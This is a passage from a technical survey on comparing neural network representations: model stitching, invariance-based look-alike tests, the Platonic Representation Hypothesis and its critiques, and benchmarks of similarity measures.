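*Model Alignment Search* gets around the problem by requiring a common variable instead of a common input. The method learns a scaled rotation for each network that gathers the activity affecting its behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies only those coordinates from one network into the other and checks whether the second network behaves as if the variable had the copied value. It makes these swaps in both directions, and also between inputs within each network, and reports the score from the worst direction.

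Grant, who proposed the method, applied it to small recurrent networks that had to count tokens and either reproduce the count, give its remainder after division by four, or round it to a multiple of three. Swapping a single number variable within each network accounted well for the behaviour. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so those networks did not encode numbers in the same way. On the task of reproducing the count, a stitch of rank two transferred the behaviour almost perfectly, while the two-way swap needed about four dimensions. This fits Grant's point that a stitch needs only a few sufficient activations.

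The method requires the researcher to name the shared variable in advance and to be able to compute the right behaviour for each of its values. That is easy for counting, but it is hard to say what the variable would be for fish and birdsong. Grant also notes that the method is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity from the swaps.

### Inputs that look alike to one network

A more direct way to tell which cue a network uses is to check which differences between inputs don't change its activations. A network that uses only colour, for example, gives the same activations for every digit on a red background. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, call such inputs identically represented inputs. To find one, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's activations nearly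 match those for a chosen image. They then pass both inputs through a second network and measure how similar its two responses are.

The measure can give different scores in the two directions. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input shares all the invariances of any other network, but the other network may not share all the invariances of the constant one. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, compared at the layer before the classifier. All scores use centred kernel alignment, and the paired values are for the two directions.

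| Training of both networks | The two networks' activations on ordinary images | Second network's response to an image and its look-alike | The same, with look-alikes chosen to differ for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 / 0.562 | 0.085 / 0.064 |
| Adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 / 0.939 | 0.096 / 0.078 |

On ordinary images, the two ordinarily trained networks look nearly identical. Their responses to look-alikes show that they ignore quite different things.

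Invariance-aware stitching builds these look-alikes into the training of the stitch. For each training image *x*, Athanasiadis and colleagues construct a look-alike *x′* for the sender, using 200 adjustment steps from random noise. They train the stitch on the look-alikes, with the receiver's own response to the same look-alike as the target, and score the stitched model on ordinary test images. When the target is the receiver's output, the objective is

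$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(B_{>\ell}(s(A_{\le\ell}(x'))),\,B(x')\big),\qquad A_{\le\ell}(x')\approx A_{\le\ell}(x)$$

The stitch receives almost the same activations as from the original images, so only the targets change. If the receiver responds to *x* and *x′* alike, the targets stay the same and the stitch learns its usual translation. If not, the stitch learns a wrong translation, and the stitched model disagrees with the receiver on ordinary images. Direct matching and Functional Latent Alignment work the same way, with the receiver's activations as targets. Training on true labels works differently, because *x′* keeps the label of *x* however the receiver responds to it.

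### The test worked by hand

In an idealised version of the coloured digits, each of the ten digits always has its own colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, and the receiver sees only shape. Ordinary stitching succeeds with a sender that sees only colour, because the stitch learns which digit each colour stands for.

Now build look-alikes for a red 0. To the colour sender, any digit on red is the same as a red 0, so suppose that the look-alikes contain all ten digits equally often. The receiver answers with the digit it sees, and the stitch gets "red" paired with each of the ten answers. Its best response is to give every digit a probability of 0.1. On a real red 0, the receiver gives 0 a probability of 1, and the agreement score is

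$$\frac{1\times 0.1}{\max(1,\;10\times 0.1^2)}=0.1$$

which is the chance level. Direct matching fails for the same reason. The receiver's activations are now uncorrelated with the sender's, so the least-squares stitch sends every image to the receiver's average activation.

| What the sender sees | Look-alikes of a red 0 | Receiver's answer to them | Agreement, ordinary stitching | Agreement, look-alikes |
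|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | a 0 on any colour | always 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only | any digit on red | each digit equally often | 100% | 10% |
| Both | another red 0 | always 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last row matters in practice because a sender that retains both cues passes even if its own later layers classify by colour alone and the stitch uses only the colour. The test can detect that a cue is missing from the sender's activations, but not that the sender or the stitch leaves it unused. Reversing the roles helps somewhat, because the shape network's look-alikes of a red 0 include a 0 on green, and a receiver that detects both cues may output 0 or 1 for that image, depending on which cue dominates.

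Look-alikes made from random noise may not contain digits. If the receiver classified them all as, say, 8, the stitch would learn to produce 8 for every colour and would match the receiver's output on one image in ten, which is again chance.

### Results on trained networks

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-18: the network itself, one with different starting weights, one trained with SimCLR before its classifier learned from labels, and the one that relied on coloured pixels. At deep cuts, ordinary stitching gave high agreement for all four. With look-alikes, agreement fell more sharply for each successive sender in that order, and it soon reached chance for the pixel-trained one. Similar patterns appeared in VGG-16, in two vision transformers and on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

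The look-alikes also largely stopped stitches from exploiting coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, probably because the receiver's response to a look-alike no longer reliably indicates the class, so the pixels predict nothing useful. Stitches trained on labels kept exploiting the pixels even on look-alikes, which is consistent with this explanation.

Pairs of adversarially trained networks agreed more than pairs that included an ordinary network, which fits the results of Nanda and colleagues. Ordinary stitching had mostly failed to reveal this difference.

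### Costs and ways to be misled

Constructing the look-alikes takes the most computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 steps for each means ten million passes through the sender's early layers for a single cut, as many passes as it took to train the whole network for 200 epochs. Each cut and each sender needs its own look-alikes, and the ResNet-18 experiments used nine cuts and three senders per configuration. The researchers also had to give up random cropping and flipping, because an altered look-alike may no longer match the original image in the sender's representation.

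A low score can come from how the stitch was trained rather than from a difference between the networks. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a large vision transformer to itself and trained the stitch on the receiver's output scores, the stitch failed to find the trivial solution, which is to pass the activations on unchanged. They count the check as failed in that case. No training objective was best throughout. Matching output scores gave the highest agreement on transformers, but the stitch also exploited unseen cues more. Direct matching avoided those cues best on the smaller transformer but generally gave lower agreement.

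Low scores are also common among related networks. In the study by Nanda and colleagues, two networks with the same architecture and training data scored only about 0.6. An unrelated pair's score is therefore best compared with that of a pair that differs only in starting weights, not with a perfect score. Part of the shortfall may arise because look-alikes made from noise are unlike anything either network was trained on, so the two networks respond to them differently.

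A high score can mislead in the opposite direction, because it depends on which look-alikes the search finds. Nanda and colleagues' adversarially trained pair scored above 0.93 on look-alikes found from random starts but below 0.1 on those chosen to separate the two networks. A pass therefore applies only to typical look-alikes. At very early cuts it covers even less, because the sender has discarded little of the image, so each look-alike closely resembles the original and the test is almost the same as ordinary stitching.

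Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check these scores against. They judge the tests by whether the results match what one would expect from how the networks were trained. They tested only image classifiers, and both networks in a pair could process the same pictures. With the ImageNet network as sender and the birdsong network as receiver, one could still build look-alikes for photographs, but the targets would again be the birdsong network's outputs for pictures of fish. With random clusters, one could not build look-alikes at all, because no network produced the clusters.

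## What cross-task stitching does to the case for shared representations

Bansal and colleagues offered stitching as evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall and larger networks recovering more of the world that casts them. Smith and colleagues reply that stitching can join an ImageNet network, a birdsong classifier and a set of random clusters, though it is hard to imagine what understanding of reality these could have in common.

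### What each side claims

Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching to similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) because the scores seemed to reflect differences that did not matter. Between a supervised network and one trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded three points. In their example, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a network's activations lowers CKA although nothing useful has changed, whereas a stitch can discard the extra coordinates. They accept that the result of stitching depends on the task, but think this is a small drawback because networks seem to learn similar representations for many natural tasks.

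The coloured digits suggest that a stitch that can discard useless coordinates can also discard whatever distinguishes the sender from the receiver, as long as the remainder predicts the label. The same result weakens another argument by Bansal and colleagues. They argued that a network trained on few images might have learned only simple features, such as the presence of sky, and one trained on many images only complex ones, such as a furry ear, which the weaker network could not decode. Since the two could be stitched, they concluded that better networks learn better versions of the same features. But the late layers of a digit network can be made to decode background colour, which their training gave them no reason to use.

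Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to come close to the best available solution. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which every image or sentence is a one-to-one record of an event. A contrastive learner trains by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the similarity it assigns to two observations is

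$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the probability of finding $x_a$ near $x_b$, and *c* is a constant. If images and sentences both record the same events one-to-one, these probabilities are the same for both. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same table of similarities, apart from the constant.

Huh and colleagues say that their argument covers only systems trained to do well on many tasks, and that a narrow system may rely on shortcuts or on representations "detached from reality". A ten-class birdsong classifier is a narrow system, and recordings of birds do not capture the same events as photographs of tench. The join with the birdsong network is therefore not a counterexample to their hypothesis, but it bears on the part of the evidence for it that includes Lenc and Vedaldi's joins between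 Places and ImageNet, the self-supervised networks of Bansal and colleagues, and the linear maps from images to language models.

Smith and colleagues accept that models may be converging and object only to treating successful stitching as a sign of it. They note that Huh and colleagues use functional alignment only as supporting evidence and rely mainly on structural measures, which compare how two networks arrange the same inputs.

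### What the unrelated joins refute

The dispute involves two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is that networks with similar representations can be stitched. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives this some theoretical support by deriving a bound on the error after stitching from kernel alignment, a structural measure. The second is that networks that can be stitched have similar representations. Successful stitching between networks trained on unrelated tasks or datasets shows that the second inference does not hold in general, but it does not count against the first.

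Cross-task stitching results do not show that any particular pair of networks differs. Smith and colleagues knew from the training data that their colour and shape networks used different cues, and the stitched accuracy added no evidence of this. Two ImageNet networks that differ only in their starting weights may well use the same cues. Stitching them successfully is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence for it than Bansal and colleagues supposed.

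Stitching worked worst at the early layers, where edge detectors are, which counts against the objection that photographs and birdsong share some real structure, such as edges. The objection doesn't apply to random clusters. But no training produced those clusters, so they can discredit the test without being evidence about what trained networks learn.

The stitching test can still be informative, because some pairs of networks fail it. Smith and colleagues conclude that not every network can be stitched onto every other. By their baseline, the Stylized sender failed at every cut, and the birdsong hybrid and the random clusters failed at the early cuts. How informative a pass is depends on how often dissimilar networks pass under the same conditions.

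### How far one success should move belief

Bayes' rule makes this dependence exact. Let *S* be the claim that two networks represent their inputs alike in whatever sense the researcher has in mind, for example by using the same cues. After a successful join,

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } S \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid S)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)}$$

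The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one. Bansal and colleagues in effect assumed a very large ratio when they wrote that networks with very different internals would fail the test.

The denominator is hard to estimate because networks can be unlike in several ways, and each makes a pass likely at different cuts.

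| How the networks differ | Stitch data | Where the join tends to succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is untrained | receiver's task | early cuts |
| The networks learned unrelated tasks | sender's task | late cuts |
| The networks use different cues | both cues predict the label | every cut, with coloured digits |

So an early success is hard to get by accident only in the second row. Even there it depends on the difficulty of the task, because plain colour patches passed at every cut of a digit network. Two sets of results cover harder tasks, the birdsong hybrid and the thousand random clusters, and both come from large networks that share neither inputs nor labels with the sender. Judged on top-1 accuracy, none of the four joins before blocks 1 and 2 passed, three of the six before blocks 3 to 5 did, and both of those before the final classifier did. Later joins passed more often,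 but twelve joins from two experiments are too few to estimate a frequency.

The next table works through three cases. All its probabilities are invented for illustration, and belief in *S* starts at 50%.

| Case | Pass if alike | Pass if unlike | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late cut, where unrelated pairs often pass | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
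| Early cut, where unrelated pairs rarely pass | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| Any cut, where the cues agree on the stitch data | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

At the late cut, a successful stitch is barely evidence for shared representations, but a failed one is fairly strong evidence against them. This agrees with Balogh and Jelasity's advice to use task-loss training only for showing that networks are not similar. However, a failure is strong evidence only if similar networks nearly always pass, and some don't. A large vision transformer failed when stitched to itself, and changing only the training method changed the accuracy of one stitch between foundation models by 27 points. If similar pairs passed only 80% of the time, the same rate as dissimilar pairs, a failure would be uninformative too.

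Passing the stitching test at several neighbouring cuts is not much stronger evidence than passing at one, because the cuts share nearly all their layers. Five independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise belief in shared representations from 50% to about 70%. With five neighbouring cuts, belief should stay much nearer to the 54% that a single pass gives.

A matched control can raise the ratio of the pass rate for similar networks to the pass rate for dissimilar ones. The researcher keeps the receiver, cut, stitch and stitch data the same, and swaps in senders known to be unlike the receiver. If these fail and the sender under test passes, the pass is evidence of similarity, but the number of controls limits how strong that evidence is. When none of *n* control senders passes, the true pass rate for dissimilar senders could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95%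 confidence, which is 95% for one control, 45% for five and 14% for twenty. If similar networks pass 90% of the time, twenty failed controls support a ratio of at least about 6, while one failed control doesn't support a ratio above 1.

The controls must also differ from the receiver in the respect being tested. With the Digit network as receiver and the Correlated images as stitch data, the colour-trained senders did better than untrained senders, the usual control, even though they ignored shape. Beating an untrained sender shows only that the sender learned something useful. To rule out a different cue, the control must be a sender that is equally accurate on the stitch data and is known to use that cue. Nobody has a list of the possible cues for photographs, which is one reason to look for invariance tests that don't require one.

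On this account, same-task stitching still provides some evidence for shared representations. Networks trained from different starting weights could be stitched with a penalty of at most three points at cuts where an untrained sender did far worse, which rules out the possibility that the sender's training didn't matter. It is also reasonable to expect two networks with the same architecture and training data to use much the same cues, and the results from stitching unrelated networks don't change that. This expectation is weaker for networks trained on different data, so the case for shared cues depends more on the low penalty, which is mostly not enough to support it.

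### Convergence measured without a stitch

Huh and colleagues rely mainly on a measure that trains nothing. Take *n* inputs and find the *k* nearest neighbours of each input, once in each network's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that both networks have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert \mathcal N_k^{A}(i) \cap \mathcal N_k^{B}(i) \rvert}{k}$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that the models that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations. It also compared vision models with language models by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to the former and their captions to the latter. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other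 vision models' were, but further training to classify ImageNet reduced the similarity, which fits the caveat about narrow tasks.

The highest alignment scores between vision and language models were only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two kinds of model shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

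Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why other similarity scores rise with model size even when nothing is shared. The first is width. For two sets of activations that are independent, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, the expected squared size of the matrix of covariances between them over *n* inputs is

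$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

and not zero. CKA inherits a baseline that grows with the ratio of coordinates to inputs, and this ratio reached 8 in the comparison of vision and language models. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of many chance matches is higher the more layers there are.

Their remedy is to shuffle which caption belongs to which image, repeat the entire analysis (including the choice of the best layers) and see what scores come out. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

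$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 would become 0.14 if τ were 0.30. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation.

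Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement on neighbours. With only 1,024 images to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make. The researchers kept the 1,024 queries but enlarged the collection searched for neighbours. When they compared each query's ten nearest neighbours, the agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

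The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion, at 1% of the collection. An idealised case makes the pattern easier to follow. Suppose that two networks sort *n* inputs into the same *C* equal groups, but that within each group their arrangements are unrelated. Each network then picks its *k* neighbours from the roughly *n*/*C* members of the group, and the expected score is about

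$$\frac{kC}{n}$$

as long as *k* is smaller than the group. With *k* fixed, the score shrinks as *n* grows, and with *k* = *n*/100 it stays at *C*/100. Fourteen shared groups would be enough to produce 0.137 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, very close to the measured 0.135. Real agreement is somewhat finer than that. With a single neighbour the fourteen groups would give 0.014, and Koepke and colleagues measured 0.058. At 15 million items the measured 0.008 is also thousands of times higher than chance, although they report that most of the matches left at that scale are near-duplicates which their filter missed.

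Because the ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues used are about 1% of their 1,024 items, Koepke and colleagues regard the "local" agreement that survived calibration as the same coarse overlap of categories. This seems right on the available data, and it makes the two papers less opposed than their titles suggest, since both find some shared structure but no shared overall geometry.

The gap may exist because captions leave out most of what an image contains. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for the ImageNet validation images. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By CKA, which mostly reflects the few strongest directions of variation, it reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. By a stricter measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of images, it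 reached only 51–58%. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine order within a class, as did vision models, so both kinds of model have fine structure but arrange it differently.

The trend with capability also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original analysis with 55 language models and found that, on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models no longer followed the line fitted to the older ones. The line partly held on two tests closer to plain text prediction. They kept the vision models fixed, so they did not test what happens when vision and language models both improve. Their extension to sound is closest to the birdsong case. On 100,000 captioned clips, agreement between an audio model and a language model fell in the same way as the collection grew, and stronger language models did not agree with the audio model any better. The short audio captions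 may be responsible.

These results help explain why stitching succeeds so easily. A hybrid that sorts photographs into ten classes needs the sender to separate only ten groups, which is even coarser than what vision and language models share. Koepke and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues for the related point that networks can agree in function without sharing structure.

Other critics object to the philosophical reading. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different models share structure, but argues that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that part of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Shuffling the pairs, as Gröger and colleagues did, controls for chance agreement but not for agreement that two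 models pick up from overlapping internet data, which is how Koepke and colleagues would expect shared categories to arise.

Researchers continue to use both kinds of evidence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), a study of networks that predict how an environment responds to actions, uses nearest neighbours as its main measure and calls stitching a "rigorous test" of functional interchangeability. That description is defensible if it means only that one network's activations can substitute for another's, but it becomes a problem when passing the test is counted as a second, independent sign of convergence.

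### Similarity measures tested against known answers

Structural measures also produce false positives. Smith and colleagues point to earlier work with artificial datasets in which representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in each network's representations, could not distinguish networks that encoded different features. So for every measure, as for stitching, we need to ask how often networks known to differ still look alike.

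Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark to answer it. They tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of their six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' predictions. The other four use networks that ought to differ because of how the researchers trained them, or layers at different depths of one network. Two of these are close to the cases in the stitching experiments:

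- **Label randomisation.** Some networks learn the true labels and others memorise partly or wholly random ones for the same inputs.
- **Shortcut affinity.** The training data contain an artificial cue that gives away the label always, sometimes or only by chance, so the networks come to rely on it to different degrees.

A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. A measure's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. Random ratings would score about 0.44 with two groups of five networks, and less with more groups. The table gives results for one graph, one text and one image network, in that order.

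| Measure | Label randomisation | Shortcut affinity |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (fit after rotation) | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 |
| SVCCA (correlated directions) | 0.80 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.36 / 0.55 |

On images, CKA and neighbour overlap separated the groups perfectly in both tests. On text, no measure in the table did well at detecting shortcuts. No measure was best for every kind of data in the full benchmark. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while neighbour overlap, which few researchers had used, ranked first for vision. Huh and colleagues used a closely related measure, so their finding that capable vision models resemble one another is supported by that kind of measure's good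 results in tests with known answers, at least for images. Their comparison of vision with language lacks this support because every test in the benchmark stays within one kind of data.

The perfect scores on shortcuts depend on the test data, in which Klabunde and colleagues had assigned the artificial cue at random, so a network that relied on the cue grouped the inputs differently from one that ignored it. On the Correlated digits, colour and shape always agree, so a colour network and a shape network would both place every 7 near the other 7s. A neighbour measure might well rate them as similar, as stitching did. Much of the measures' advantage over stitching may therefore come from the test data, and a stitch trained on images in which colour and digit vary independently would also have separated the two networks. In practice, researchers can randomise a cue only if they already suspect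 that networks rely on it.

Klabunde and colleagues also concede that they cannot fully control what a network learns, and that two networks with identical behaviour may still differ inside. They looked only at the last hidden layer. Their 24 measures do not include stitching, but their groups of networks would suit it because the networks in each group share inputs and differ in known ways. Stitching every pair at several cuts would measure how often dissimilar networks pass, and that rate could replace the invented one in the likelihood ratio above.
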